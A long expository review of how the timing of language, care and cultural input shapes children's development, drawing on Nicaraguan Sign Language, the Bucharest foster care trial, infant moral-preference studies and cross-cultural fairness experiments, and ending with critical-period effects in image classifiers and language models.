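Deaf children without access to a language often invent *homesign*, a system of gestures for communicating with their families. The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow and others have documented it in several cultures. Children combine pointing with gestures that resemble what they mean, and put them in a regular order that their mothers' gestures don't follow. They use the system to name things, comment on them and ask for what they want.

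Homesign does not seem to prepare a child for later language the way early speech or sign does. The two adolescents who still struggled with ASL after seven years had both used homesign. One reason may be that homesigners rarely see anyone use their system fluently. Their parents usually understand the gestures but keep speaking, and hearing relatives who do gesture to them never use the gestures with one another.

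A child who receives flawed input can do much better. Researchers have described a deaf boy who learned ASL only from his deaf parents, neither of whom signed fluently. He consistently followed rules they applied only sometimes, and acquired others they did not show him. Evidently a single child can regularize a language and add to it. But Senghas and Coppola (2001), in *Children Creating Language*, knew of no individual who had produced a complete language from nothing.

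### A new sign language in Nicaragua

Until the 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another. Deafness seldom ran in families, and no deaf community spanned generations. According to Senghas and Coppola, this changed when a school opened in Managua in 1977 with 25 deaf pupils. The school admitted many more from 1979, a vocational school for adolescents followed in 1980, and by 1983 the schools served more than 400 deaf students. *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* gives the founding year as 1974 and the number of deaf pupils in 1983 as 251. By either account, hundreds of deaf young people could meet every day.

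The teachers concentrated on lip-reading and spoken Spanish, with little success. But the pupils could gesture freely on the buses and in the school grounds, and they soon developed a rudimentary sign language. New children of various ages arrived every year and learned it from those already there. None of them knew a signing deaf adult, so any grammar the language gained had to come from its users.

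Senghas and Coppola studied spatial modulation to find out which signers created the grammar. In spatial modulation, a signer moves a sign towards a particular place instead of making it in front of the chest. For example, directing both "see" and "pay" to the left can show that somebody saw a man and paid the same man. Spoken languages have no such device, so the pupils couldn't have copied it from Spanish.

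Twenty-four signers watched a two-minute cartoon and retold it to a deaf friend. Thirteen had joined the community by 1983 and eleven after that. The first group's signing serves as a proxy for the signing available for the second group to learn from.

| Spatial modulations per verb | Joined by 1983 | Joined after 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Marking that two signs concern the same person or thing | 0.63 | 0.88 |
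| Other uses | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The newer signers used the device more than the first group did for one grammatical function, although they had been signing for an average of 8 years, compared with 14 for the first group. The difference appeared among signers who had joined by the age of 10. Those who started later in childhood or in adolescence used the device about equally in both groups. If experienced signers were developing the grammar, the first group should have used the device more.

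Each comparison between newer and older signers who started at similar ages involved only eight people, and the researchers tested for a difference in just one direction. Some pairs of signs will share a location by chance, but this should affect both groups equally. Besides being young, the newer children had the clear advantage of arriving when a system was already in use, so they may have been no more inventive than the first pupils.

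The way signers described motion also changed across cohorts. When a ball rolls down a hill, rolling is the manner of motion and downwards is the path. In 2004, Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek reported that the gestures of hearing Nicaraguans combined the two in a single movement, as did much of the first cohort's signing. Later cohorts usually produced one sign for the manner and another for the path, which allows a signer to combine "roll" with any direction.

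Homesigners don't make this separation consistently. *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* reports that Turkish homesigners described about half of such events with a single combined gesture, and about 35 per cent with the path alone. They can express either part by itself, as when one homesigner wiggled his fingers in one spot to show snowflakes fluttering. But they rarely produce the two parts one after the other, the way children learning an established sign language do.

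Hearing people's gestures may still have supplied other raw material for the new language. In *From Seed to System*, Kocab, Senghas and Pyers (2022) compared 34 signers from three cohorts with 16 hearing Spanish speakers who didn't sign, to look for the origins of six facial and body movements that accompany questions in the language.

Senghas and Coppola suggest that an isolated child may be able to create a language but run out of time because the child's sensitive period ends first. Successive groups of children can each continue where the last group stopped. Having others to sign with may also matter. The first Nicaraguan pupils had no earlier signers to learn from, but unlike homesigners they had friends who signed back, and they developed a shared system. The next pupils had both friends and predecessors, and they went further. Both probably contribute, although no study has varied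 them separately. Young learners in a community can exceed their input, but they seem to need the community to do so.

### Language and false beliefs

Conversation also gives children evidence about other people's minds. Even from a simple question like "Where are my keys?", a child can learn that the speaker wants something and doesn't know where it is. Psychologists often test children's understanding of minds with a false-belief task. Sally thinks a cookie is in the drawer, but it is in the desk, and the child has to say where she will look first. To answer correctly, the child must set aside what it knows and reason from Sally's mistaken belief.

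Deaf children who start learning sign language late tend to pass false-belief tests late. The delay also appears on tests that use pictures or the direction of a child's gaze, so the wording of the questions is less likely to explain it. In 2009 Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported that adults from the first cohort of signers in Nicaragua did worse than younger signers from the second cohort on a false-belief task that required little language. The adults also had fewer signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. When the researchers tested them again about two years later, they had learned more of these signs and their false-belief scores had risen. The improvement shows that some understanding of false beliefs can develop in adulthood, but the new signs may not have caused it, because the adults had also had two more years of conversation.

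Watching people is apparently a poor substitute for talking about what they think. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* draws that conclusion from deaf adults who still relied on homesign. They had observed ordinary social life for decades but had nobody to discuss other people's thoughts with.

Some evidence on shorter delays comes from *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure to sign language*, in which Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2020) tested 33 American children aged 4 to 12 who signed fluently. Twelve of them had first been exposed to ASL at ages from three months to seven years. These children did about as well as native signers on false-belief questions about signed stories, answering 80 per cent correctly compared with 82 per cent. On the whole signed test, which also covered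 lies, sarcasm and moral judgements, they averaged 75 per cent and native signers 83. Children with longer delays scored lower, even after the researchers allowed for current ASL skill and nonverbal intelligence.

One of the largest gaps was on moral questions. Late-exposed children got 70 per cent of these right in the signed test, and native signers got 91 per cent. In a version that used pictures and little language, the two groups scored 74 and 73 per cent. The signed questions may have been harder in ways that depend on early conversation, or long signed stories may have put late learners at a disadvantage. Richardson and her colleagues doubt the second explanation, because all the children did better on false-belief questions when a signed story accompanied them. They compared types of question only in exploratory analyses, so the moral result needs to be replicated.

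They also recorded activity in the right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the right ear that responds strongly in adults to stories about what people think. Children heard nothing but watched a signer tell stories about thoughts, about people's appearance and relationships, or about physical events. The researchers calculated an index of how selectively the area responded to thoughts:

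selectivity = 100 × (response to thoughts − response to social facts) ÷ (response to thoughts − response to physical events)

A score of 100 means social facts produce no more activity than physical events do, and 0 means they produce as much as thoughts do. Native-signing children averaged 55 and late-exposed children 26. The late-exposed children's brains responded to thoughts about as strongly as the native signers' did, but also responded strongly to social facts, such as two girls playing on the same soccer team. Younger hearing children also show this less selective pattern.

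Richardson and colleagues infer that language experience directly shapes how the brain comes to represent minds, but the evidence is suggestive at best. Only eight late-exposed children provided usable scans, their selectivity was unrelated to their test scores, and a silent film produced no difference between the groups. Relationships with siblings or classmates could also explain part of the link, since a child without a shared language may have fewer of them. Among 36 adult signers, those who had started signing late had no reliable reduction in selectivity. These adults were not the children in the study, so the comparison doesn't show that any child caught up, though it fits with recovery after a fairly short delay.

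### How sharply the sensitive period ends

Researchers have argued for decades over whether language learning has a cut-off age. Much of the dispute concerns immigrants learning a second language. The later they start, the less skilled they eventually become, but this decline continues across starting ages into old age, and some people who start as adults come close to native speakers. Critics of the critical-period explanation therefore attribute the decline to something more gradual, such as general cognitive ageing. Mayberry replies that these learners all had a first language in early childhood, so studying them can't show what happens to people who didn't.

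The evidence on first languages doesn't show a sharp age cutoff either. In one study of deaf college students, accuracy in recalling ASL fell linearly as the age at which they started signing rose from birth to 15. In Nicaragua, signers who started between six and a half and ten used spatial modulations nearly as often as those who started earlier (1.3 per verb, compared with 1.5), while those who started after ten used about half as many (0.7). This looks more like a sudden drop, but the researchers chose the age bands, and groups of eight are too small to distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual decline.

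The answer probably also differs between skills. *Somatosensory processing in deaf and deafblind individuals*, a 2022 review, suggests that a severe delay may cause an irreversible loss of complex syntax but harms the processing of meaning less. Martin can follow basic ASL sentences but still struggles with complex ones after 30 years of daily signing. The Nicaraguan adults' false-belief scores, by contrast, rose within about two years. By the definitions used for vision, complex grammar may have a critical period, while vocabulary and the understanding of beliefs appear to have only sensitive periods.

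## Which social and moral capacities depend on care or culture

Deaf children of hearing parents often have a loving family but little language they can perceive. Children in Romania's state institutions had no regular caregiver, so they missed much of the talk, play and touch a caregiver provides. McLaughlin, Sheridan and Nelson (2017), in *Neglect as a Violation of Species-Expectant Experience*, count a stable, responsive caregiver among the inputs human development relies on. If they are right, children in institutions should have trouble forming attachments and getting on with other people, and moving them to a family should help.

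Comparing adopted children with those left behind is a poor test of this idea. As Lucy King and Kathryn Humphreys explain in AJP Audio's *Dr. Lucy King and Dr. Kathryn Humphreys* (2023), adoptive parents may choose children who are already doing better, so the difference between the two groups might have existed before the adoptions.

### The Bucharest trial

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by assigning children to foster care at random. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how researchers recruited 136 children, aged 6 to 31 months (22 months on average), from six institutions, starting in April 2001. The researchers excluded any with genetic syndromes, fetal alcohol syndrome or an unusually small or large head. They then drew names from a hat to decide which children would move to foster families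 and which would receive the usual care. They also recruited 72 children of similar ages who had always lived with their own families.

The foster care was unusually good. The team chose and trained the foster parents, and its own social workers supported them. Psychiatric News' *Quality Family Placement Has Dramatic Impact on Child Development, AJP Study Finds* calls the arrangement "qualitatively different from American foster care". The trial tested the effect of well-supported foster families, so an ordinary foster home might help less. The researchers assessed the children at 30, 42 and 54 months of age. Local authorities took over the foster homes at 54 months, and the researchers have followed the children into early adulthood.

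The researchers did not try to keep the other children in institutions, and many of them later moved to families. By about age 12, individual children had spent between 4 and 100 per cent of their lives in institutions, according to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*. The main analyses still compare the original randomly assigned groups, because regrouping children by where they ended up would bring back the selection problem. This makes the estimates conservative, as *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* points out. Suppose living in a family adds 10 points to a test score, every child assigned to foster care stays in a family, and 40 per cent of the other children move to one and benefit equally. The groups will then differ by only 6 points.

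### Attachment and social behaviour

In a study published in 2010, Anna Smyke and colleagues used a version of the Strange Situation to test the Bucharest children's attachment to their caregivers at 42 months. They classed 49 per cent of the foster care group as securely attached, compared with 18 per cent of the usual-care group and 65 per cent of the children who had never lived in an institution, so foster care had closed about two-thirds of the gap between the other two groups.

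A low rate of attachment in an institution doesn't necessarily mean the children have lost the capacity for it, because a child whose carers change with every shift may have nobody to become attached to. The recovery suggests that many of the children could still form an attachment after a year or two with little opportunity, much as Sugita's monkeys could still learn to tell faces apart after a long period without seeing any.

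Behaviour towards strangers recovered less well. Psychiatrists distinguish between two problems. Some children rarely seek or accept comfort from anyone, while others are overfamiliar with people they don't know and may walk off with a stranger without looking back. In Bucharest, signs of the first problem soon fell close to the level of children raised in families, but overfamiliar behaviour was more persistent. A child can therefore bond with a new parent and still lack ordinary caution around strangers, so attachment and social behaviour are better treated as separate outcomes.

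Some social benefits of foster care lasted for years. Alisa Almas and colleagues reported in 2012 that teachers rated the social skills of eight-year-olds who had entered foster care before 20 months about as highly as those of classmates raised in their own families. Children who had entered later got lower ratings, similar to those of the usual-care group. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that the foster care group was less irritable than the usual-care group at age 16.

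Because the project measured many outcomes, any one of these results could be due to chance. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (King, Guyon-Harris and colleagues, 2023) reduced this risk by pooling 7,088 observations from nearly 20 years of the trial. The observations covered IQ, physical growth, electrical activity in the brain and five kinds of psychiatric symptoms. The foster care group did better overall, and the benefit stayed about the same size as the children grew up. The benefit was largest for IQ and for disorders of attachment and social relations.

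HMP Global Learning Network quotes the researchers' claim of "strong and conclusive causal evidence" that deprived children benefit from high-quality family care. Random assignment to foster care justifies that claim, but it doesn't show which part of family life helped, because foster parents provided conversation, toys, outings and individual attention all at once. Some children also left the study over the years. *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability*, for example, includes tests at about age 18 for only 89 of the original 136 children.

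The evidence that timing mattered is weaker than the evidence that foster care helped. Smyke and her colleagues found more secure attachment among children who entered foster care before 24 months, and the teachers' ratings showed a cut-off at 20 months. But random assignment determined only who went to foster care. A child's age at placement depended mostly on how old the child was when the project began, and children who moved later had also spent longer in an institution. Their worse outcomes could come from missing a sensitive period, or from a longer stay that would have done equal harm at any age. Separating these explanations would require comparing children who spent equally long in an institution at different ages. The cut-off ages also differ between outcomes, and with about 68 children in foster care, a gradual decline can easily look like a sharp one.

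### Callous-unemotional traits

Unlike attachment, which is about whom a child turns to when upset, concern for others shows in how a child reacts when someone else is upset. Psychologists use the term *callous-unemotional traits* for a lack of guilt, little interest in other people's feelings and shallow emotions. Children who score high on these traits are more likely than others to become persistently aggressive or antisocial.

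Humphreys and colleagues (2015) measured the traits in the Bucharest children at age 12, using a questionnaire that a parent or other caregiver filled in. According to the review *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, average scores did not differ significantly between the foster care and usual-care groups, but children in usual care were 7.2 times as likely as those in foster care to score above a cut-off for high traits. The effect of foster care was stronger in boys than in girls.

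These results could both be correct if good care mainly prevents extreme scores, since a few extreme scores make little difference to an average. But a ratio based on a few children is unstable. For example, if 7 of 50 children in one group and 1 of 50 in the other exceed the cut-off, the first group is seven times as likely to score high, but one more high-scoring child in the second group would cut the ratio to 3.5. The figure of 7.2 is therefore reasonable evidence that foster care lowered the risk, but a poor estimate of the size of the effect.

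In a further analysis, part of the effect seemed to depend on how readily the caregiver had responded to the boy's distress at 42 months. The caregiver's warmth did not explain the effect in the same way. This fits the idea that contingent responses matter in particular. A child who gets comfort when it cries sees what it looks like to take someone's distress seriously. However, the researchers randomly assigned homes, not how responsive the caregivers were. Boys who were already more affectionate may have drawn quicker responses, and the most responsive caregivers may also have described their boys more kindly eight years later.

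There is little evidence on whether later experience can restore concern for others. The same review describes a six-week compassion course for adolescents in foster care, who were nearly 15 on average. They practised mindfulness and cognitive behaviour therapy techniques in groups. Their self-reported callous-unemotional traits did not change significantly compared with those of adolescents on a waiting list. But six weeks of classes is very different from years with a responsive parent.

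Broad developmental damage could explain many of these social problems. McLaughlin and colleagues argue that children in institutions get so little stimulation that they fall behind in associative learning (connecting events that occur together), which then holds back language, self-control and general intelligence. The foster care group still had an advantage of about nine IQ points in early adulthood. Children who find it hard to follow a conversation or control an impulse will probably get on worse with classmates, even if their capacity for affection is intact. Harlow's monkeys still learned fairly well in the laboratory while their social behaviour collapsed, which points to a specific social loss. In the Bucharest children, however, IQ and attachment both suffered and both improved. It is harder to explain by general damage alone why comfort-seeking and overfamiliarity followed different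 courses, or to account for the finding about responses to distress. The trial establishes that deprivation harms social development, but only weakly supports the claim that each social capacity depends on its own input.

### Infants and helpers

Some psychologists think that infants prefer kind behaviour long before care or culture could have taught them to. The best-known evidence comes from *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants*, a 2007 paper by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom. Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill and fail. Sometimes a second shape, the helper, pushed it up from below, and sometimes a third, the hinderer, pushed it down from above. An experimenter then offered the infant both the helper and the hinderer. Fourteen of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. When the shapes pushed a lifeless object instead, infants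 had no clear preference.

Damian Scarf and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in 2012. The climber bounced up and down when it reached the top of the hill, and the infants might have liked whichever shape they associated with the bouncing. When Scarf's team made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, infants tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes did not point up the hill in these displays, so the infants may not have understood that it wanted to reach the top.

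The ManyBabies project, in which many laboratories run the same infant experiment, then tested the hill scene with a much larger sample. Its report, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, draws on 567 infants aged 5½ to 10½ months from 37 laboratories. About 49 per cent of those who saw a climber chose the helper. Of those who saw a lifeless object instead, about 56 per cent chose the shape that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from an even split. The report concludes that the preference for helpers is weaker than earlier work suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist.

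This result is strong evidence against the original estimate. In 2007, 26 of 28 infants chose the helper, and if the true rate were close to that, a study with twenty times as many infants would almost certainly have detected it. Hamlin worked on the project, so hostility to her theory can't explain the result. However, infants in the new study watched videos, whereas those in the first study watched real objects move. Infants sometimes learn less from a screen, so a smaller preference might still appear with live displays.

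The ManyBabies result doesn't directly refute experiments that use different scenes, such as one character sharing fairly and another unfairly. But many of those experiments had samples about as small as the 2007 study's. Until large groups of laboratories repeat them too, it would be unwise to treat a preference for helpers in the first year of life as established.

Newborns may still look more at some kinds of social event. Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, showed five-day-old babies two looping videos side by side. Grey balls without faces approached or avoided each other in the first experiment, and helped or hindered each other on a slope in the second. In the control versions only one ball moved by itself, and the other was inert. Eighteen babies watched each version. The figures are average seconds of looking:

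| Videos | Approach or help | Avoid or hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Approach and avoidance, two active balls | 44.5 | 25.1 |
| Approach and avoidance, one inert ball | 30.6 | 30.8 |
| Helping and hindering, two active balls | 45.6 | 30.1 |
| Helping and hindering, one inert ball | 31.6 | 37.5 |
| Helping and hindering, repeated with new babies | 45.2 | 28.2 |

In each of the three groups that saw two active balls, 14 of the 18 babies looked longer at the friendlier video. The agreement among the groups is impressive, and five days is very little time to learn about helping. But the researchers could not repeat the control version, because the first author changed universities and lost access to newborns.

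The controls also leave open the simpler explanation that babies might prefer to watch movement that continues in the direction it started, without any notion of help. The first ball tries to go up in both videos, but it then goes up in the helping video and down in the hindering one. The control version can't rule this explanation out because the inert ball never tries to go anywhere. Geraci and colleagues describe approach and avoidance as non-moral, and they acknowledge a long-standing suspicion that older infants may simply favour characters whose actions match those of others.

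Babies may also look longer at something without approving of it, as people do when they stare at accidents. If the newborn result holds up, it is good evidence of an early bias in attention but weak evidence of moral judgement. That bias could lead babies to watch the interactions from which they later learn about helping. The result would not show that concern for others develops without care, because even an early preference can depend on experience. A duckling's early preference for its mother's call, for example, depended on sounds it had heard in the egg.

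### Refusing unequal shares

Older children can show what they think of a situation by giving something up to change it. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. The children in each pair were of the same sex and a similar age. They sat facing each other across an apparatus on which an experimenter laid out a share of sweets or other small treats for each child. One child, aged 4 to 15, alone decided whether to accept the division, so that both got their shares, or reject it, so that neither got anything.

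Some divisions were equal, with one treat each. The unequal divisions gave the deciding child one treat and the partner four in about half of the pairs, and the reverse in the rest. The researchers counted children as averse to inequality if they rejected unequal divisions more often than equal ones. This comparison matters because a child might reject any offer out of boredom or curiosity about the apparatus.

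Children in all seven societies gave up a treat to stop a partner from getting more. They began doing this by age 4 to 6 in Canada and the United States, but not until about age 10 at the Mexican site, a Maya village of about 500 people. Only children in Canada, the United States and Uganda also refused to get more than their partner, and they began several years after they first refused to get less.

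The widespread refusal may have little to do with fairness. A child who turns down one treat so that a partner loses four helps nobody, and an earlier experiment by the same team suggested that spite explained such choices among American children. Blake and colleagues think the refusals may express an early sense of fairness that centres on oneself, or a wish not to fall behind a rival. They suggest that rivalry would explain why refusals started late in the Mexican village, where more of the children knew one another and may have competed less. On that reading, children in all seven societies share a concern about their own standing.

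Accepting four treats when a partner gets one is ambiguous too. Rejecting the offer makes the outcome equal, but the partner also loses a treat. A child in Peru or Senegal who accepts may be greedy, or may think it silly to destroy five treats for the sake of equality. Other studies have found that children in some non-Western societies share more equally than Western children do. The experiment therefore shows that societies differ in whether children give up their own treats to enforce equality, but not that children in four of them don't care about treating others fairly.

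It is also unclear what in the three societies encouraged children to refuse an advantage. Western parents often urge children to be independent, which might make the children worry more about their reputation. Adults in societies where strangers often trade with each other also tend to divide money more equally in experiments. The Ugandan result doesn't fit a simple contrast between Western and other societies, though the Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers. Testing children elsewhere in Uganda who have similar customs but no such contact would help show whether the contact affected the result.

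Seven societies are also too few to establish a human universal, particularly because none of them lived by foraging, herding or small-scale gardening. The researchers didn't test adults either, and children who accept an advantage at 12 may refuse it at 25.

### Generosity and local norms

Comparing children with the adults around them can show whether the children are moving towards local custom. Bailey House and colleagues did this in *Ontogeny of Prosocial Behavior across Diverse Societies* (2013), with 326 children aged 3 to 14 and 120 adults from six societies that included foragers, herders and city dwellers. In one game, children could give a partner a reward without giving up any of their own, while in the other they had to give up part of their own reward to do so.

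Children became more generous with age in much the same way everywhere when they could give without losing anything themselves. When they had to give up something of their own, generosity fell in all six societies as children approached middle childhood. After that the societies diverged, as children's choices moved towards those of the adults in their own community. This divergence with age is easier to explain if children learn local norms over several years than if the differences between societies come from inborn temperament.

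Children might also grow to behave like the adults in their society because they come to face the same practical conditions. A child in a community where food is scarce may become less generous without being told what is right. House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020), in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, therefore measured norms directly in eight societies. They asked adults which choice was right, and these judgements predicted how other adults in the same society behaved. They also told children that a particular choice was right or wrong, and observed whether this changed their behaviour.

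Children's responsiveness to the new norms developed similarly in all eight societies. It grew in middle childhood, at about the time the societies began to differ in how willing children were to give something up for others. House and colleagues conclude that children everywhere develop the same psychology for learning norms, and that different norms then produce different behaviour.

The experiment supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. A few words from an adult changed children's choices, so norms can influence generosity. But two developments can happen at the same age without one causing the other. Children of that age also start to manage their impulses better, spend more time with other children and, in many places, go to school.

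The similar timetable also doesn't show whether the readiness to learn norms depends on experience or appears with age regardless. Every child in the eight societies had grown up among people who praised, scolded and gossiped, so comparing healthy communities like these can't distinguish the two possibilities. The evidence would have to come from children who grew up hardly ever hearing anyone judge conduct. Deaf children who learn a first language late might provide some of it, but the moral questions that Richardson and her colleagues asked them tested their understanding of other people's actions, not how readily they adopt a new norm.

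### The four questions for each capacity

The table applies the four questions from the start of the subject to five capacities. "Strong" and "weak" describe the evidence for each answer, and "missing" means no study described so far can answer the question.

| Capacity | Was the input near-universal? | Does its absence impair this capacity in particular? | Does timing matter? | Can later input repair the loss? |
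|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | **Strong:** yes, sustained personal care | **Strong** that attachment suffers, **weak** that the loss is specific | **Weak:** earlier foster care went with better results | **Strong:** largely, in early childhood |
| Concern for others | **Weak:** probably, responses to distress | **Weak:** more high scores for callous-unemotional traits, mainly in boys | **Missing** | **Weak:** foster care in infancy helped, a short course in adolescence didn't |
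| Understanding of minds | **Strong:** yes, conversation in a shared language | **Strong** that false-belief understanding is late, **weak** that language alone is responsible | **Weak:** longer delays went with lower scores | **Weak:** some Nicaraguan adults improved within about two years |
| Readiness to learn norms | **Strong:** yes, people who approve and disapprove | **Missing** | **Weak:** it grows in middle childhood, but nobody has shown that it later closes | **Missing** |
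| Content of norms | **Strong:** no, it differs between societies | **Strong** that children's costly choices come to resemble local adults', **weak** on which experiences cause this | **Weak:** societies diverge from middle childhood | **Missing:** the experiments didn't follow children who moved between societies |

The row for attachment is the fullest because it is the only one with a randomized trial of the missing input over several years. The same trial provides most of the evidence on concern for others, but that result depends on one questionnaire and a cut-off score. Cross-cultural studies provide good evidence of when the readiness to learn norms appears, but they don't show what experience it depends on, so calling it experience-expectant would be a guess.

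"Morality" covers all five capacities and probably others, and neither "experience-expectant" nor "experience-dependent" describes them all. Children in different societies come to different views about when to share, so morality as a whole is not experience-expectant, which would require every normal childhood to lead to much the same morality. It is probably not experience-dependent as a whole either, since that would require children to bring nothing to it except a general ability to learn. Such an ability alone would make it hard to explain why children pick up norms on a common timetable, or why children in seven very different places object to getting less than a partner.

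A single moral act also draws on several capacities. To refuse four sweets because a partner will get only one, a child may need to care about the partner, realize that the partner will feel cheated, know that people nearby expect equal shares, and want to meet that expectation. An experimenter who sees the child take the sweets can't tell which of these was missing. The child might have had too little care to develop much concern for others, too little conversation to work out what the partner thinks, or a good upbringing in a village where people don't waste food to protest unequal shares.

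Moral development, like language development, depends on expected input and takes its content from the local culture. But the values a child learns can be morally bad in a way that a language can't. A child who receives all the expected input, including devoted parents, good friends and plenty of conversation, may still learn to admire revenge if the community admires it.

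## Timing and childlike input in artificial neural networks

The Bucharest researchers couldn't randomize the age at which each child moved to foster care, but experimenters can choose exactly when an artificial neural network receives each experience. Such a network is a program that learns by adjusting a large set of numerical weights. It has no hormones or maturing brain cells, so if an early experience affects it more than the same experience does later, learning alone can produce a sensitive period.

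### Blurred pictures

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained an image classifier on 32-by-32-pixel photographs. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each picture to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. After a chosen number of epochs (passes through the training pictures), they switched to sharp pictures for another 160 epochs. If the blur had lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the finished network's error rate was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp pictures.

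They also blurred the pictures for just 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. The blur did the most harm during the early phase of rapid learning, at around epoch 30, and little or no harm later. This fits the definition of a sensitive period.

The kind of early input mattered too. Networks first trained on upside-down pictures or shuffled labels recovered fully. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less lasting harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues compare this result to the way darkness prolongs a kitten's sensitive period. Noise contains no information about photographs, whereas training on blurred photographs teaches a network to classify them without fine detail.

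To find out what had changed inside the network, the researchers estimated each weight's Fisher information, F. Changing a weight by a small amount δ alters the network's output roughly in proportion to F × δ², so a weight with a low F hardly affects the output. In normal training, the total F across all weights rose quickly and then fell, even as accuracy kept improving slowly. Networks were most vulnerable to blur around the time this total was high. Early blur also made the network depend mainly on its top layer, the one furthest from the picture, and if the blur ended late, this dependence hardly changed afterward.

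The damage is less permanent than it first seemed. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the effect, then reset the learning rate to its starting value when training switched to sharp pictures. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, and engineers usually lower it during training. Resetting it nearly closed the gap in accuracy, so the period was sensitive rather than critical by the definitions used for animals. A falling learning rate can't be the whole cause, because Achille and colleagues also found the effect with a constant rate. Pawlak reports that resetting the rate helps less when the early corruption affects only some categories of picture.

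*Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) describes a hypothesis that newborns' blurry vision helps the visual cortex learn to combine information across large parts of a scene.

### Two pathways in competition

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, looked for the cause of critical periods in a network simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up. Two separate pathways, like two eyes, contribute to the output.

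Suppose the network has to learn a feature of strength 10, and pathways A and B currently contribute a and b. Each pathway learns in proportion to the remaining error, 10 − (a + b), and learns faster the stronger it is. If the researchers block B from the start, A grows until it contributes all 10. The error is then zero, so B doesn't grow when they unblock it. If they block B only after each pathway has reached about 5, the error is already near zero and nothing changes. Deeper networks increase the stronger pathway's advantage.

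Kleinman and colleagues also removed one feature permanently from the open pathway, and the blocked pathway later learned only that feature. This matches an experiment by the anatomist Ray Guillery, in which damage to part of the open eye's retina let the deprived eye take over the corresponding area. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) applied a similar idea to ordinary image classifiers by blurring only the right half of each picture. The effect again depended on having enough layers.

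In the model, competition alone produces a lasting effect of early deprivation, without any change in the capacity to learn. The model can't establish whether the same competition occurs in a kitten's cortex, which Gorzek and Trachtenberg dispute. The linear network as a whole still learns the feature at full strength, so the early block changes which pathway carries the feature but not how well the network performs.

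### A second language learned late

Besides learning a second language less well the later they start, people who emigrate as adults rarely forget their first language entirely. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested whether language models show the same two effects. They trained two kinds of model, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, from scratch on 600 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of each language, in several schedules:

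- **Together.** German or Finnish alternated with English from the start.
- **One after the other.** The model made six passes through German or Finnish, then six through English alone.
- **First language continued.** The model learned German or Finnish first, then English mixed with more of the first language.
- **Reduced plasticity.** The schedule was one language after the other, but with a penalty that made the weights harder to change once English began.

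Models that learned English late did as well in it as models that learned both languages together, or slightly better. They also forgot almost all of their first language once training on it stopped, unless the researchers kept some of it in the training data. When English came first, the models forgot it in the same way. Training for 48 passes per language instead of six did not produce either effect seen in humans, who tend to learn a later language less well and to retain their first.

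Both effects appeared when the researchers reduced plasticity. During the second language, the model minimized

error on the second language + λ × penalty for changing weights important to the first

and they used Fisher information to estimate which weights were important. With λ at zero the model was fully plastic, and with a high λ it kept its first language but learned almost nothing of the second. The researchers chose a λ at which the model finished about equally good at both. The size of the effects therefore depends partly on that choice and can't be compared directly with the size in people.

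Constantinescu and colleagues tested the claim that any successful statistical learner must show critical-period effects. Their models learned successfully without showing these effects, which refutes the claim. The result doesn't show that the human effects are innate, because people may lose plasticity through experience even if GPT-2 doesn't. The opposite claim, that only innate constraints can explain such effects, could also be refuted by a single counterexample. The blurred-picture experiments provide one for vision, but not for language.

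The GPT-2 models in the counterexample may not count as fully successful, because they chose the grammatical sentence in about 75 per cent of test pairs, while people agree with the test's answers 89 per cent of the time. A more serious challenge to the counterexample is that the researchers restarted the learning rate when the second language began. This is normal practice, but Pawlak's results suggest that it restores plasticity, so it may have hidden an effect that a steadily falling rate would have revealed.

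Results for speech models were similar. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, used recordings of parents talking to young children. Models that switched to English after more training in Japanese or French distinguished English sounds as well as those that switched early, or better. Models trained longer on English before switching away from it tended to forget more of it, the reverse of the human pattern. Early experience still had an effect, because no model that started with another language matched one trained only on English, but a short period of the first language did more harm than a long one.

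### Traces of a forgotten language

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) imitated international adoption by training speech-recognition models on one language and then switching abruptly to another. After a switch from German to French, the model's accuracy on German fell to 25.9 per cent, about the same as the original German decoder scored when given scrambled sound. Its accuracy on French reached 93.6 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent for a model that had never been trained on German.

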